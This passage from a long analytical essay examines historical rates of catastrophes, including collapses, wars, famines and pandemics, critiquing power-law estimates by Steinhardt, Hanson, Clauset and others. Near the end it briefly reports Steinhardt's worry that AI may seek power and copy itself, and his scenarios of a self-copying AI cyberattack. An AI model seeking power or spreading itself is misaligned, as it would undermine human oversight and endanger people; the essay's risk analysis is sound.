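Rome's case is more mixed. The city shrank from around 1 million people to around 30,000, a loss of 97 per cent. Kemp thinks many residents left because the government stopped distributing free grain, and sackings and epidemics gave them further reasons to go. The loss equals about 1.5 per cent of the 60 to 70 million people the empire ruled at its peak, so it would barely change the empire's total population.

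The effects of Rome's fall varied by province. Britain lost its towns and coinage within a lifetime, whereas the main change for an aristocrat in southern France would have been paying his taxes to someone else. Kemp suggests that a peasant in Spain might hardly have noticed the fall.

These are sketches of what people might have experienced, and Kemp gives no population figures for them. They support the claim that the political effects varied, but they can't show whether the population of Spain or southern France held steady, because a peasant who hardly noticed a change of ruler could still have lost half his neighbours to plague. This evidence doesn't settle whether the western empire as a whole meets the threshold for a regional depopulation.

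### Whether survivors were healthier

Kemp goes further than most of the transformation school in arguing that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse. His main evidence comes from skeletons. Adult height reflects diet and disease in childhood, cavities suggest a diet heavy in starch, and bone damage can be a sign of infection or injury. In Mycenaean Greece, kings were about 6 centimetres taller than peasants. After the Bronze Age states fell, men's heights in the eastern Mediterranean rose, and women's heights, which had already been rising slowly, rose faster.

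Italy shows a similar pattern. People there were growing taller before Rome's rise, but the trend slowed so much under the empire that its citizens were 8 centimetres shorter than if it had continued. After the western empire fell, people across continental Europe grew taller, and their skeletons had fewer bone lesions and bad teeth. Kemp's explanation is plausible. Without tax collectors, farmers kept more of their grain and could grow a wider range of food, and fewer people lived in crowded towns where infections spread.

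But taller skeletons are compatible with huge losses of life and may even result from them. If many people die, the survivors have more land each and can demand higher wages, as happened after the Black Death. Kemp acknowledges this survivor effect. Adult height also depends on conditions during the years of growth, so the tall skeletons belong mostly to people who grew up after the fall and are poor evidence about those who were already adults when it happened.

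Migration alone could also explain a rise in average height, since Kemp says that people outside the Roman Empire were taller than those inside it. He also interprets height inconsistently. He counts women's faster growth after the Bronze Age as an improvement, but when women's heights fell after the Black Death, he suggests that better living conditions had brought puberty forward and stopped growth sooner. If both a rise and a fall can mean better health, the claim can't be tested with height alone.

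The graves archaeologists find may also not represent the whole population. Richer people tend to have more visible graves. If they are over-represented before a collapse, when inequality was greatest, the average for that period is too high and the later improvement was larger than it looks, which would help Kemp's case. But people who died on the road or were buried hastily in pits are easy to miss, and that would hide the harm done by the collapse.

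Kemp also cites a study of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East, dating from 12,000 to 400 BC. Violent injuries were most common when the first states formed and again when the Bronze Age states fell. He attributes the later violence to small groups of armed men trying to build new states, not to neighbours turning on one another. Even if he is right, the collapse was just as violent for the people who lived through it.

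### What continuity can hide

Kemp reports estimates that Babylonia lost up to 75 per cent of its people and Greece 40 to 60 per cent at the end of the Bronze Age. He considers these figures highly uncertain and probably exaggerated, because fewer houses and graves may mean that people moved away rather than died. He compares this with the Syrian civil war, which killed around 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million, or about twenty for every death.

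The comparison supports his view that most people flee, but it probably understates how many past refugees died. Syrian refugees could reach countries with food, medicine and international aid, whereas people leaving Greece in the twelfth century BC would have found several neighbouring states failing too.

Rapa Nui shows how little the survival of descendants reveals about population loss. The ancient islanders' closest relatives are the present-day Rapanui, whose ancestry is still mostly Polynesian. Judged by its living descendants, the society never collapsed, although it lost about 19 in 20 of its people in the 1860s. McAnany, Yoffee and their contributors acknowledge such losses and blame colonial conquest for them. But the argument from descendants would apply equally to a population that had never shrunk.

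Even a national disaster may not show up in the archaeological record. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, studied pollen in a bog at Slieveanorra, an upland in the north of Ireland where farming was always difficult. They used layers of volcanic ash from known eruptions to locate the Black Death and the famines of 1315, 1740 and 1845 in the peat. None of these events lastingly changed how people used the land. They conclude that the community either escaped or recovered within a generation. The pollen cannot show which, so a famine that killed a third of the farmers could look the same as no famine if their children soon replaced them.

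## The view that death tolls follow a measurable pattern

Some forecasters estimate the risk from recorded death tolls, rather than from the fate of governments or the physical evidence in bogs and graves. They list the wars, famines and epidemics described in written sources and divide each death toll by the number of people alive at the time. They then use the frequency of events that killed 1% of people, which are fairly common, to estimate how often to expect events that kill 10%.

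### Steinhardt's list

For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt wrote a program to collect Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He left out genocides because many of those deaths already appear under wars. He kept every event that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the world's people, which gave him 85 events: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine.

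A stricter set contains only the 1% events, of which there are 17. Eleven happened after 1500, which makes about two per century, or a 2 per cent chance each year. Steinhardt counts from 1500 because he suspects that many earlier disasters are missing from the record. He also tested, decade by decade, whether the rate of events in the broader set changed between 1500 and 1900, and found no sign that it did. This is only weak evidence of a steady rate, because a test on a few dozen events over forty decades could miss a moderate change.

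The strict events vary widely in the share of the world's people they killed. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same post, lists them all. The Black Death killed 27.2 per cent and the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, killed 14.9 per cent. Next come the An Lushan Rebellion, an eighth-century civil war in China, with 4.6 per cent, the Second World War with 3.1 per cent and the influenza pandemic of 1918 with 2.2 per cent. The other twelve, which include all eight famines, each killed between 1.0 and 1.7 per cent.

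### Where the 0.2 per cent comes from

Steinhardt's rate for 10% events, 0.2 per cent a year, is an extrapolation. No event since 1500 has come close to killing a tenth of humanity, and his list has only two 10% events in more than 2,200 years, both plagues. Among the events above 1 per cent, he found that frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, a pattern known as Zipf's law. An event ten times as severe is then ten times as rare, so a rate of 2 per cent a year for 1% events becomes 0.2 per cent for 10% events.

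Zipf's law is a special case of a power law, which has the form:

Chance that an event's severity exceeds s = k × s^(−α)

The constant k sets how common the events are overall, and α sets how fast they become rarer as s grows. A smaller α makes very large events less rare. Zipf's law is the case where α = 1.

A direct count of two events in about 2,250 years gives a rate of roughly 0.09 per cent a year, less than half of Steinhardt's extrapolated figure. The absence of 10% events since 1500 is weak evidence either way. At 0.2 per cent a year, one would expect about one such event in that time, but there would be a 35 per cent chance of seeing none.

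The slope is a bigger concern. If frequency falls in proportion to severity, half of all events above 1% should also be above 2%, but only two of the 11 events since 1500 are. A standard fit to those 11 gives α of about 2.7, with a margin of error of about 0.8, and at 2.7 a 10% event would be hundreds of times rarer than a 1% event. A fit to all 17 gives about 1.4. Steinhardt's figure therefore combines a rate based entirely on events after 1500 with a slope that depends on much older plagues. Historians are more likely to have missed an ancient famine than the Black Death, so the older part of the list probably makes giant events look like a larger share of all events than they were.

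With α at 1.4, the rate of 10% events is about 0.09 per cent a year, the same as the direct count. The two figures agree partly because both depend largely on the same two plagues. Even so, 0.2 per cent looks somewhat high.

The count also depends on which death tolls are used. Nielsen (2013), in *Impacts of demographic catastrophes*, compiled a separate list to test whether disasters had slowed the growth of the world's population. He used some of the highest published estimates to avoid being accused of understating the disasters. He puts the Black Death at 19.7 per cent of the world's population, the Plague of Justinian at 12.5 and the An Lushan Rebellion at 15.4, though the last figure is based on a Chinese census drop of 36 million that he suspects is exaggerated. If that figure were right, there would be three short 10% events in 2,000 years, a rate of 0.15 per cent a year.

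### Why the largest events can hold most of the deaths

Steinhardt fitted one slope to every kind of disaster. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) gathered published estimates of α for each kind separately, and the estimates differ a great deal.

| Deaths from | α | An event ten times as deadly is rarer by a factor of | Total deaths in the next tenfold band, compared with the band below |
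|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 1.8 | 5.5 times as many |
| Wars, earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.6 | 3.9 times as many |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 | 2.6 times as many |
| Steinhardt's fit to all causes | 1 | 10 | the same |
| Floods | 1.35 | 22 | 0.45 times as many |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 | 0.4 times as many |

The third column is 10 to the power α, and the last column is calculated from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 wars each killed more than 1,000 people and that α is 0.41. Then about 390 of them killed more than 10,000 people, 150 killed more than 100,000, and 60 killed more than a million. Each tenfold band has about 1/2.6 as many wars as the band below it, but each war kills about ten times as many people, so the band's total deaths are about 10/2.6, or 3.9, times as high. If the pattern holds all the way up, the highest tenfold band contains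 about three-quarters of all deaths.

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every band contains the same number of deaths. When α is above 1, small events cause most deaths. Hanson therefore sets aside terrorist attacks and floods as threats to humanity as a whole but worries about wars and plagues. He argues that anyone willing to pay to prevent small wars should be willing to pay far more to prevent the largest ones.

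Hanson also noticed that α tends to fall as one moves from a disaster's physical size to its consequences. For hurricanes it is about 1 for energy, 0.98 for financial losses and 0.58 for deaths, so large hurricanes kill more people than their energy alone would suggest. He thinks this may reflect what he calls social collapse, a loss of productivity out of proportion to the original shock, but he says it might have other causes. A large hurricane can, for example, hit more crowded places.

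The argument depends on the power law holding far beyond the events used to fit it, and Hanson admits that these exponents are known only within the range of the data. Earthquakes, for example, have the same α for deaths as wars, so the same reasoning would imply that most earthquake deaths come from earthquakes that kill a large fraction of humanity. But an earthquake shakes a limited area, and most people live outside it, so the curve for earthquakes has to bend downwards somewhere between the highest recorded death toll and the world's population. This objection is much weaker for wars and epidemics because they can spread, but their curves could bend too.

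### When a disaster runs out of people

Even for wars, a plain power law eventually gives a death toll larger than the number of people alive. Hanson considers two ways to fix this. Let S be the death toll that the power law gives, T the world's population just before the disaster, and D the number of people who actually die.

With a hard cutoff, D is the smaller of S and T. A disaster kills everyone if S is above T and leaves some people alive if S is even slightly below it. (Hanson wrote D = max(T, S), but then even the smallest disaster would kill everyone, so he must have meant the minimum.) A hard cutoff fits a disaster in which people differ little in their ability to survive.

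With a soft cutoff, the last survivors are much harder to kill than the first victims:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster four times as severe as would be needed to kill everyone under the hard cutoff has S = 4T, or 32 billion. Then 1/D = 1/(4T) + 1/T = 5/(4T), so D is four-fifths of T. About 6.4 billion people die and 1.6 billion survive. At S = T, half survive. For small disasters the soft cutoff makes almost no difference. If S is 80 million, D is about 79 million. Hanson uses the soft cutoff because people differ in their remoteness, stored food, health and ability to defend themselves.

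The estimated risk of the worst disasters depends heavily on the cutoff. Using a power law roughly like the one for war deaths and a hard cutoff, Hanson gets a chance of about one in 1,000 per year of a disaster that kills everyone. With the soft cutoff, he gets a chance of one in 500,000 per year of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people alive. Both calculations use the same war data, and we can't tell from them which cutoff is right because no war has come close to either.

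They can, however, cast some doubt on the curve itself. If α is 0.41 and a war that kills everyone comes once in a thousand years, wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity should come about 2.6 times as often, or once in 400 years. Steinhardt's strict list has no such war. Nielsen's list has the An Lushan Rebellion, if its highest estimated death toll is right, and the Mongol conquests, which he puts at 11.3 per cent of humanity over 35 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson, because ancient armies could not reach most of the world. Even so, the record suggests either that 0.41 is too low or that the curve bends before it reaches a tenth of humanity.

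### How well the pattern fits wars

The idea that war deaths follow a power law comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied wars from 1820 to 1945. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested it with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted only battle deaths, and found that the 51 wars with at least 7,061 of them fit a power law well, with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. That exponent describes how common wars of exactly a given size are. The exponent for wars above a given size, which is the kind Hanson uses, is always one lower, or 0.53 here. This means that multiplying the size by ten makes wars above it about 3.4 times as rare.

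Clauset also found that wars start at random intervals, on average every 1.9 years. Combining the two patterns gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one war in any hundred years with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, 16.6 million. A war with a billion battle deaths would kill more than 10 per cent of people alive today. Clauset's median forecast for the wait until such a war is 1,339 years, according to the science magazine Nautilus. At a constant rate, that is about a 5 per cent chance per century of a loss that large from war alone. Counting civilian deaths would raise that chance.

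These forecasts assume that the process that produces wars has not changed since 1823. The data are consistent with that, but Clauset calculates that the relative peace among large powers would have to last about another century to be statistical evidence of a change. His sample is small, and a few very large wars dominate it.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much larger set of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians. They also counted killings by the bloodiest dictatorships. They estimated α at about 0.63 to 0.67, depending on whether they adjusted for population, which makes a war ten times as deadly about four to five times as rare.

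If α is below 1, the power law has an infinite average. As historians add more wars to the list, the average death toll never settles on a value, because sooner or later a new war is large enough to raise it again. The true average must be finite, since no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population sits at infinity, fitted a power law on the stretched scale, and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people in today's terms, the recorded average is about 18 million deaths. Their estimate of the true average, which they call the shadow mean, is about 37 million, because it accounts for wars that are possible but have not happened yet.

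That estimate is reliable only if the fitted curve continues all the way up to the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb tested whether missing data would change α by deleting random conflicts from the list and refitting, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of cases. But random deletion is a lenient test, because small ancient wars are much more likely to be missing from the record than large ones.

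### Whether to count deaths or shares

The results also depend on whether a researcher counts deaths or shares of the world's population. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars with at least 50 million deaths come about every 345 years. If they scale each war's deaths to the present population, the interval falls to about 104 years. A war that killed 2 million people in a world of 200 million then counts as 72 million deaths in a world of 7.2 billion.

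Steinhardt divides death tolls by the world's population, which forecasters need to do to estimate the chance of events that kill 1% or 10% of people. Clauset does not, arguing that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He finds little evidence for that assumption, and notes that dividing by a fast-growing population will nearly always make wars seem smaller over time.

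Clauset is right that we have no good reason to expect a war between two countries to grow with the population of a third. But whether a tenth of humanity will die is a question about shares, however the data were fitted. If the number of deaths in the worst wars has stayed about the same while the population has grown, then old shares overstate the chance of a 10% event today, and the rate from Clauset's method is the better guide. If larger populations do produce larger wars, Steinhardt's rate is better. The difference between the two rates matters at least as much as the disagreement over α.

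### Why wars grow so large

A fitted curve is more trustworthy if something explains it. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths in wars between 1946 and 2008. A war can become large by starting with heavy fighting, lasting a long time or escalating, and they conclude that escalation matters most. With each further year of fighting, yearly deaths have about a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling or more, and a 1 per cent chance of rising tenfold or more. Large decreases are about equally likely.

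They then simulated wars by drawing a length and a first-year death toll from the historical record and multiplying the yearly deaths by a random factor from the real data each year. The simulation came close to the real distribution with these random factors, but produced too few large wars between states without them. This helps explain why a power law might hold. If a war that has killed 10,000 people is as likely to double its death toll as one that has killed 10 million, there is no particular size at which the pattern should change.

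Once a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year, it becomes slightly more likely to calm down than to escalate, so there are fewer giant civil wars than a power law would predict. Clauset and colleagues suggest this is because rebels can't raise taxes and conscript soldiers as states can, and because a single country has a limited number of people available to fight.

The evidence on wars between states is weaker than the good match suggests. The yearly data contain too few of them to build a model, so Clauset and colleagues borrowed the escalation factors from civil wars, started each war at 20 times the size, and got the best match when they applied two factors per year instead of one. They chose among three versions partly by how well each fitted. The rule about civil wars may also not extend to older ones, because it covers only battle deaths. The An Lushan Rebellion, a civil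 war, is the deadliest war by share on Steinhardt's strict list, but most estimates of its toll include far more than battle deaths.

### Whether epidemics follow a power law

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to epidemics of the past 2,500 years. They concluded that deaths from epidemics are "extremely fat-tailed", meaning that the largest death tolls follow a power law with a small α, and that pandemics may threaten humanity's existence. They therefore argued that people who judge precautions by the usual death toll will always think them excessive.

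Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. A power law with α of about 0.34 fits the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people, but a lognormal distribution fits all 72. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Over a limited range it closely resembles a power law, but its slope gets steadily steeper, so the very largest events are rarer than under a power law.

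To compare the power law with the lognormal distribution, Corral generated artificial epidemics from the lognormal and ran the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The results looked just like those for the real epidemics. He also fitted α repeatedly, leaving out more of the small epidemics each time. Under a true power law α should stay about the same, but it rose from 0.34 to 0.45 and eventually above 1, as expected for a lognormal distribution. The power law on its own did fit the 21 largest epidemics well enough, but Corral points out that this also happens with artificial lognormal data, so the fit doesn't show which distribution is right.

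The choice of distribution and of α greatly changes the estimated chance that an epidemic kills 800 million people, a tenth of today's population. For an epidemic that has already killed a million, that chance is about 10% under the power law with α at 0.34 and about 5% with α at 0.45. Under Corral's lognormal distribution, it is about 1.5%. The same 72 epidemics support all three estimates. Corral says the risk can be enormous even under a lognormal distribution. He calculates that an epidemic that has killed a million people would go on to kill about 109 million on average. Under the power law, the average is infinite. Neither average accounts for vaccines or modern medicine.

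There is also a theoretical reason to expect a power law. If R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1, the outbreak dies out quickly. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows until people change their behaviour or governments step in, which pushes R back down. Corral notes that if this response keeps R close to 1, the simplest model of contagion gives a power law with α = 1/2, not far from the 0.45 he finds for the largest epidemics. But he doesn't treat such a simple model as a substitute for better data. In a severe enough epidemic, the response might fail, or might push R so far below 1 that the outbreak ends early. The historical exponent would be a poor guide in either case.

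## The view that the modern world breaks the comparison

Kemp, Steinhardt and others calculated their rates mostly from periods when a famine in China or a coup in Rome had little effect on most people elsewhere. Many scholars think the world has changed so much that these rates are no longer a useful guide, but they disagree about whether the rates are now too low or too high. Pessimists hold that a breakdown can now spread everywhere, and that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) add dangers that no list of past disasters includes. Optimists point to medicine, trade and food storage, and to the absence of any 1% event since 1961.

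### From many worlds to one

The Han dynasty in China fell in 220 and the Parthian Empire in the Middle East in 224. Rome began half a century of civil war in 235, and the Kushan Empire in India and Central Asia broke up around the same time. A changing climate and epidemics probably contributed to all four crises. Davies (2024) still counts them as separate in *From Regions to the World*, because these economies depended so little on one another that Western Europe could fall apart while China recovered.

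Davies argues that a global crisis requires a global system, in which a large share of what ordinary people make and use depends on long-distance trade. Silver and sugar crossed the oceans in the sixteenth century, but most people still lived on what their own region produced. Davies therefore dates the first truly global crisis to 1914–1945.

That crisis partly supports both sides. It included two 1% events, the influenza of 1918 and the Second World War, and the Great Depression hit China, India and Africa as well as the United States. But no event killed a tenth of humanity, the world's population grew over the period, and the United States helped rebuild the countries that suffered most. Davies borrows Tainter's idea that healthier neighbours tend to rescue or take over a failing society. He concludes that a connected world is less likely to collapse than an isolated society was, but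 that a collapse would be far worse, because there might be no healthy neighbours left. He also thinks recovery would be harder because the easily reached fuels and ores are gone.

David Manheim, a catastrophic risk researcher, made a similar argument in a forum post, *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* (2020). He added that past conquests may hide how often states were about to collapse, since a weak state was likely to be invaded first. Nobody can invade the whole world from outside, so a failing world system would have to collapse. A commenter, MichaelA, replied that invasions also caused many collapses, so a world with fewer of them might be safer than the record suggests. Manheim agreed that it is not obvious whether connections make the world more fragile on balance. Settling this from the record would require counting both the collapses that invaders prevented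 and those they caused.

Kemp is more pessimistic. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp in the magazine Noema, that he sees today's world as a single "Global Goliath" and thinks humanity is most vulnerable at the height of its achievement.

### The Late Bronze Age

The pessimists' favourite historical model is the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC. Bronze was about nine parts copper to one part tin. The copper came from Cyprus and some of the tin from as far away as Central Asia, so no kingdom could easily make bronze alone. Greek palaces, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the Syrian port of Ugarit traded with one another, and their rulers signed treaties and married into one another's families.

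Then several things went wrong within a few decades. A drought set in that lasted at least 150 years, and earthquakes struck one city after another. Letters from Ugarit contain pleas for grain, and Egyptian inscriptions describe attacks by raiders whom historians call the Sea Peoples. Unknown attackers destroyed Ugarit around 1185 BC. The Hittites abandoned their capital, and the Greek palaces fell. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, the archaeologist Cline (2024) maintains that the Mycenaean Greeks and the Hittites did collapse, even though some of their culture survived.

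*Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of ten regions joined by political and commercial links to test whether one failure could have caused the others. A region fails if it has fewer than two political links to stable regions or loses more than two-thirds of its commercial links. Its failure cuts its links to other regions, which may then fail too.

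In the model, removing any one region brought down at most one other. Removing 27 of the 45 possible pairs caused no further failures, but removing the Hittites with either Ugarit or Egypt destroyed the whole network. Linkov and colleagues dismiss the pairing with Egypt because Egypt did not totally collapse. They think the fall of the Hittites and Ugarit may have started the real cascade. After those two are removed from the model, Western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan fail next, followed by Greece and Crete, then Egypt, and finally Assyria and Babylonia.

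But this scenario also ends with Egypt's collapse, which is why they rejected the other one. Assyria survived too. Linkov and colleagues chose the threshold of two political links because one link made the network too robust, while three made it collapse without any shock. The model therefore shows that a cascade could have happened under a rule chosen to make cascades possible, but not that one did.

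The aftermath also varied widely. According to the Science News review *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, which covers Cline's later book, some societies recovered after a few centuries, others slowly declined and a few prospered. The Late Bronze Age is good evidence that connected states can collapse at around the same time, but weaker evidence about mass death, since Kemp considers the largest estimates of population loss in Greece and Babylonia exaggerated.

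### The fragile world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humanity may one day invent something that destroys civilisation by default. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that many useful inventions together could do the same. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

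The simplest version of his argument is arithmetic. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each part independently has a chance F of failing in a given year, then:

Chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F)^N

A family farm once needed a few things, such as draught animals, a blacksmith and people to run it. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and specialised mechanics. Suppose, with invented figures, that it needs 100 such things and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is 9.5 per cent. If the farmer has an independent second supplier for each, the chance of losing at least one falls to about 0.01 per cent, because both of its suppliers would have to fail together. Connections can therefore make a system much safer, provided that the backups are independent.

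Suppliers that seem independent often depend on the same source. Car makers thought they had several suppliers of metallic paint until the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut the one factory that made the pigment for all of them. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing in which 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. He also argues that firms spend too little on preventing such failures. A firm can lose no more than its own business, so it has little reason to pay to protect everyone who depends on it.

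Manheim describes what would prove his argument wrong. Fragility might stop growing if new technology favoured robustness over efficiency, if societies became rich enough to afford spare capacity everywhere, or if engineers learned to find weak points before they failed. A worldwide collapse also requires that people can't return to simpler methods, that failures stay rare long enough for societies to become very complex, and that the failures spread or share a cause.

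Each condition is plausible, but Manheim gives no probability for them together. The paint shortage is also evidence against his argument, because it was large enough to reveal the weakness but far too small to cause a collapse. Calling a collapse "almost certain" also means little without a time period. A constant hazard of 0.01 per cent a year would make a collapse almost certain over 100,000 years but leave a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one over the next century.

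Other researchers make the same point about vulnerability, meaning how badly a particular shock hurts a particular society. Seth Baum argued in 2023 that humanity's survival through 200,000 years of volcanoes and asteroids is poor evidence about today's risk, because hunter-gatherers had different weaknesses. A solar storm that wrecked power grids would not have harmed them. Moersdorf, Jehn and colleagues modelled the loss of fertiliser, irrigation, machinery and pesticides after such a catastrophe and found that crop yields would fall by 35 to 50 per cent worldwide. The death toll would also depend on food stocks and on how much animal feed people could eat.

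Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that nearly every threat to a tenth of humanity would act through the global system. They draw on earlier work that attributes worsening crises to growing human activity, more connections and less diversity. Slow pressures can then build up unnoticed, separate stresses can coincide, and one failure can set off others. This is useful for identifying dangers, but it doesn't provide a rate of collapse to replace the one estimated from past societies.

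### Whether large populations are safer

Larger populations should be less vulnerable to bad luck. Three chance deaths would be a disaster for a village of ten, but in a city of a million, chance births and deaths nearly cancel out. Volatility measures how widely a population's yearly growth rate varies. If people's fates are independent, it falls as N to the power −1/2, where N is the number of people, so a population four times as large is half as volatile.

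Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, tested this on censuses of 228 indigenous populations in Brazil between 1749 and 2023. They calculated 1,353 growth rates, grouped them by population size and measured the spread, or volatility, within each group. Volatility fell only as population size to the power −1/4, so a population had to be sixteen times as large to be half as volatile.

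Their explanation is that people who share food, land and diseases tend to do well or badly together. If the fates of any two people have a correlation ρ, the variance of the growth rate, which is the square of its volatility, is:

Variance = (s² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here s² is the variance that each person contributes. When ρ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the usual rule holds. To match the Brazilian data, ρ has to fall in proportion to 1/√N, so N people fluctuate roughly as much as √N independent people would. Hamilton and Walker infer that a population that would need 100 members to persist if their fates were independent may need 10,000.

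The populations in the study were very unlike modern ones, typically with 400 to 500 people. The slope comes from 13 size groups, starting at one person and doubling each time, so even 10,000 people is above nearly all the data. The populations were also growing by about 3 per cent a year on average, so this is a study of uneven growth, and it can't include groups that died out before anyone counted them. The method may also exaggerate the effect, because each size group mixes many societies, and lasting differences in their growth rates look like volatility.

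If the rule held for all 8 billion people, Hamilton and Walker's fitted line implies that the world's growth rate would vary by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, and ordinary fluctuations would practically never produce a 1% event. The danger to a large population comes from a single shock that reaches everyone, such as a new influenza virus, and the Brazilian slope doesn't show how often such shocks occur. Hamilton and Walker suggest that shared staple crops, markets and central institutions tie people's fates together in large societies. They call the wider application of their rule a hypothesis to be tested.

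### New hazards

Steinhardt thinks new technology does not by itself make base rates useless, because people have invented many technologies and none had caused a 1% event by his definition. He looks for inventions that resemble the causes of past disasters. Engineered pathogens copy themselves, as natural ones do, and their designers could make them unlike anything human immune systems have evolved to resist. Nuclear weapons make the worst possible war more destructive, and war is already one of the main causes on his list.

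The absence of a nuclear war so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since then would still have been 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 10 per cent. The record therefore rules out only very high annual rates, and a rate of 1 per cent would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century.

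Steinhardt worries most about AI because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and coordinate in groups, and may seek power. He acknowledges that it could also help prevent famines and limit climate change. In 2022 he estimated that AI added 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent chance of a 10% event in the next 25 years. The total of 15 per cent is equivalent to a hazard of about 0.65 per cent a year, more than three times his historical rate.

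The 5 per cent comes from a count of past events, but the 10 per cent for AI is a personal judgement that cannot be checked against any record. If the historical rate is closer to 0.09 per cent a year, as a direct count of the two great plagues suggests, the historical part of the forecast is only about 2 per cent over 25 years, and AI makes up roughly four-fifths of the total.

AI systems have become far more capable since Steinhardt made that estimate. His later essay, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), describes four possible AI catastrophes, including a self-copying cyberattack that brings down the world's digital infrastructure and the misuse of AI to make deadly pathogens. None is likely on its own, but he thinks that together they deserve attention. The essay makes the danger easier to picture but does not revise his 10 per cent estimate.

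Some of the alarming estimates are for hazards that also existed in the past, so they can be checked against the historical record. Davies puts the chance of a natural pandemic as bad as the Black Death at about 0.3 per cent a year. At that rate, there should have been about seven in the 2,250 years that Steinhardt's list covers, but the list contains only one. Some natural pandemics may be missing from the record, but it is very unlikely that six on that scale are.

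### The calm since 1961

The last 1% event was the Chinese famine that ended in 1961. An event would now have to kill 80 million people within ten years to qualify, and none since then has come close. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population, and even twice that number would fall well short. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, but over more than four decades.

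Optimists see this as a sign that the world has become safer. Kemp himself, according to Wismayer, calls vaccines, the eradication of smallpox and low infant mortality genuine achievements. Davies credits wealth and human inventiveness with solving one serious problem after another since about 1720. Trade lets a country import grain after a bad harvest, and Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage have probably reduced famine permanently. He is less confident about war, because he attributes its decline to American dominance, which he thought in 2022 might already be ending.

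The 65 years without a 1% event are, by themselves, weak evidence that the rate has changed. If these events still happen at 2 per cent a year, the chance of a gap that long is exp(−1.3), or about 27 per cent. The 2 per cent rate includes the quiet years. Counting only the period from 1500 to 1961, which had eleven events, gives a rate of 2.4 per cent and lowers the chance to about 21 per cent. Neither probability is low enough to reject the old rate.

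Still, the 65 quiet years are some evidence that the rate has fallen. Suppose a forecaster initially thought the rate was equally likely to have stayed at 2 per cent a year or fallen to 0.4 per cent. At the lower rate, 65 quiet years have a 77 per cent chance. After seeing them, the forecaster should be about 74 per cent confident in the lower rate.

The argument that the modern world is safer is stronger when it rests on particular causes. Eight of the 17 events on Steinhardt's strict list are famines. If famines made up the same share of events after 1500, and no famine could again kill 1% of humanity, the rate of 1% events would fall from 2% to just over 1% a year. But none of the listed famines killed close to 10% of humanity, so ending such famines would do little to reduce the chance of a 10% event.

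Both 10% events on the list were outbreaks of plague, a bacterial disease that antibiotics can now cure if patients get them early, so neither is likely to happen again in its old form. A new virus would have no such cure ready, and a vaccine takes time to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into use about a year after scientists identified the virus. The mumps vaccine, the fastest before them, took about four years.

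## How often populations fell before written records

Lists of wars, famines and plagues go back about 2,500 years, and each entry depends on someone having written down a death toll. For earlier times, archaeologists estimate population from the remains people left behind, mostly by counting radiocarbon dates. This method can show how often a region's population fell, roughly how far, and for how long, but not how many people a disaster killed.

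### From a dated seed to a population curve

According to *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP*, the archaeologist John Rick introduced the method in 1987. The Rapa Nui studies also used it, on the assumption that larger populations leave more material that can be radiocarbon-dated.

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays after they die. A laboratory measures how much is left in a seed, bone or piece of charcoal and calculates an age with a margin of error. Calibration then turns that age into a range of possible calendar years, each with its own probability.

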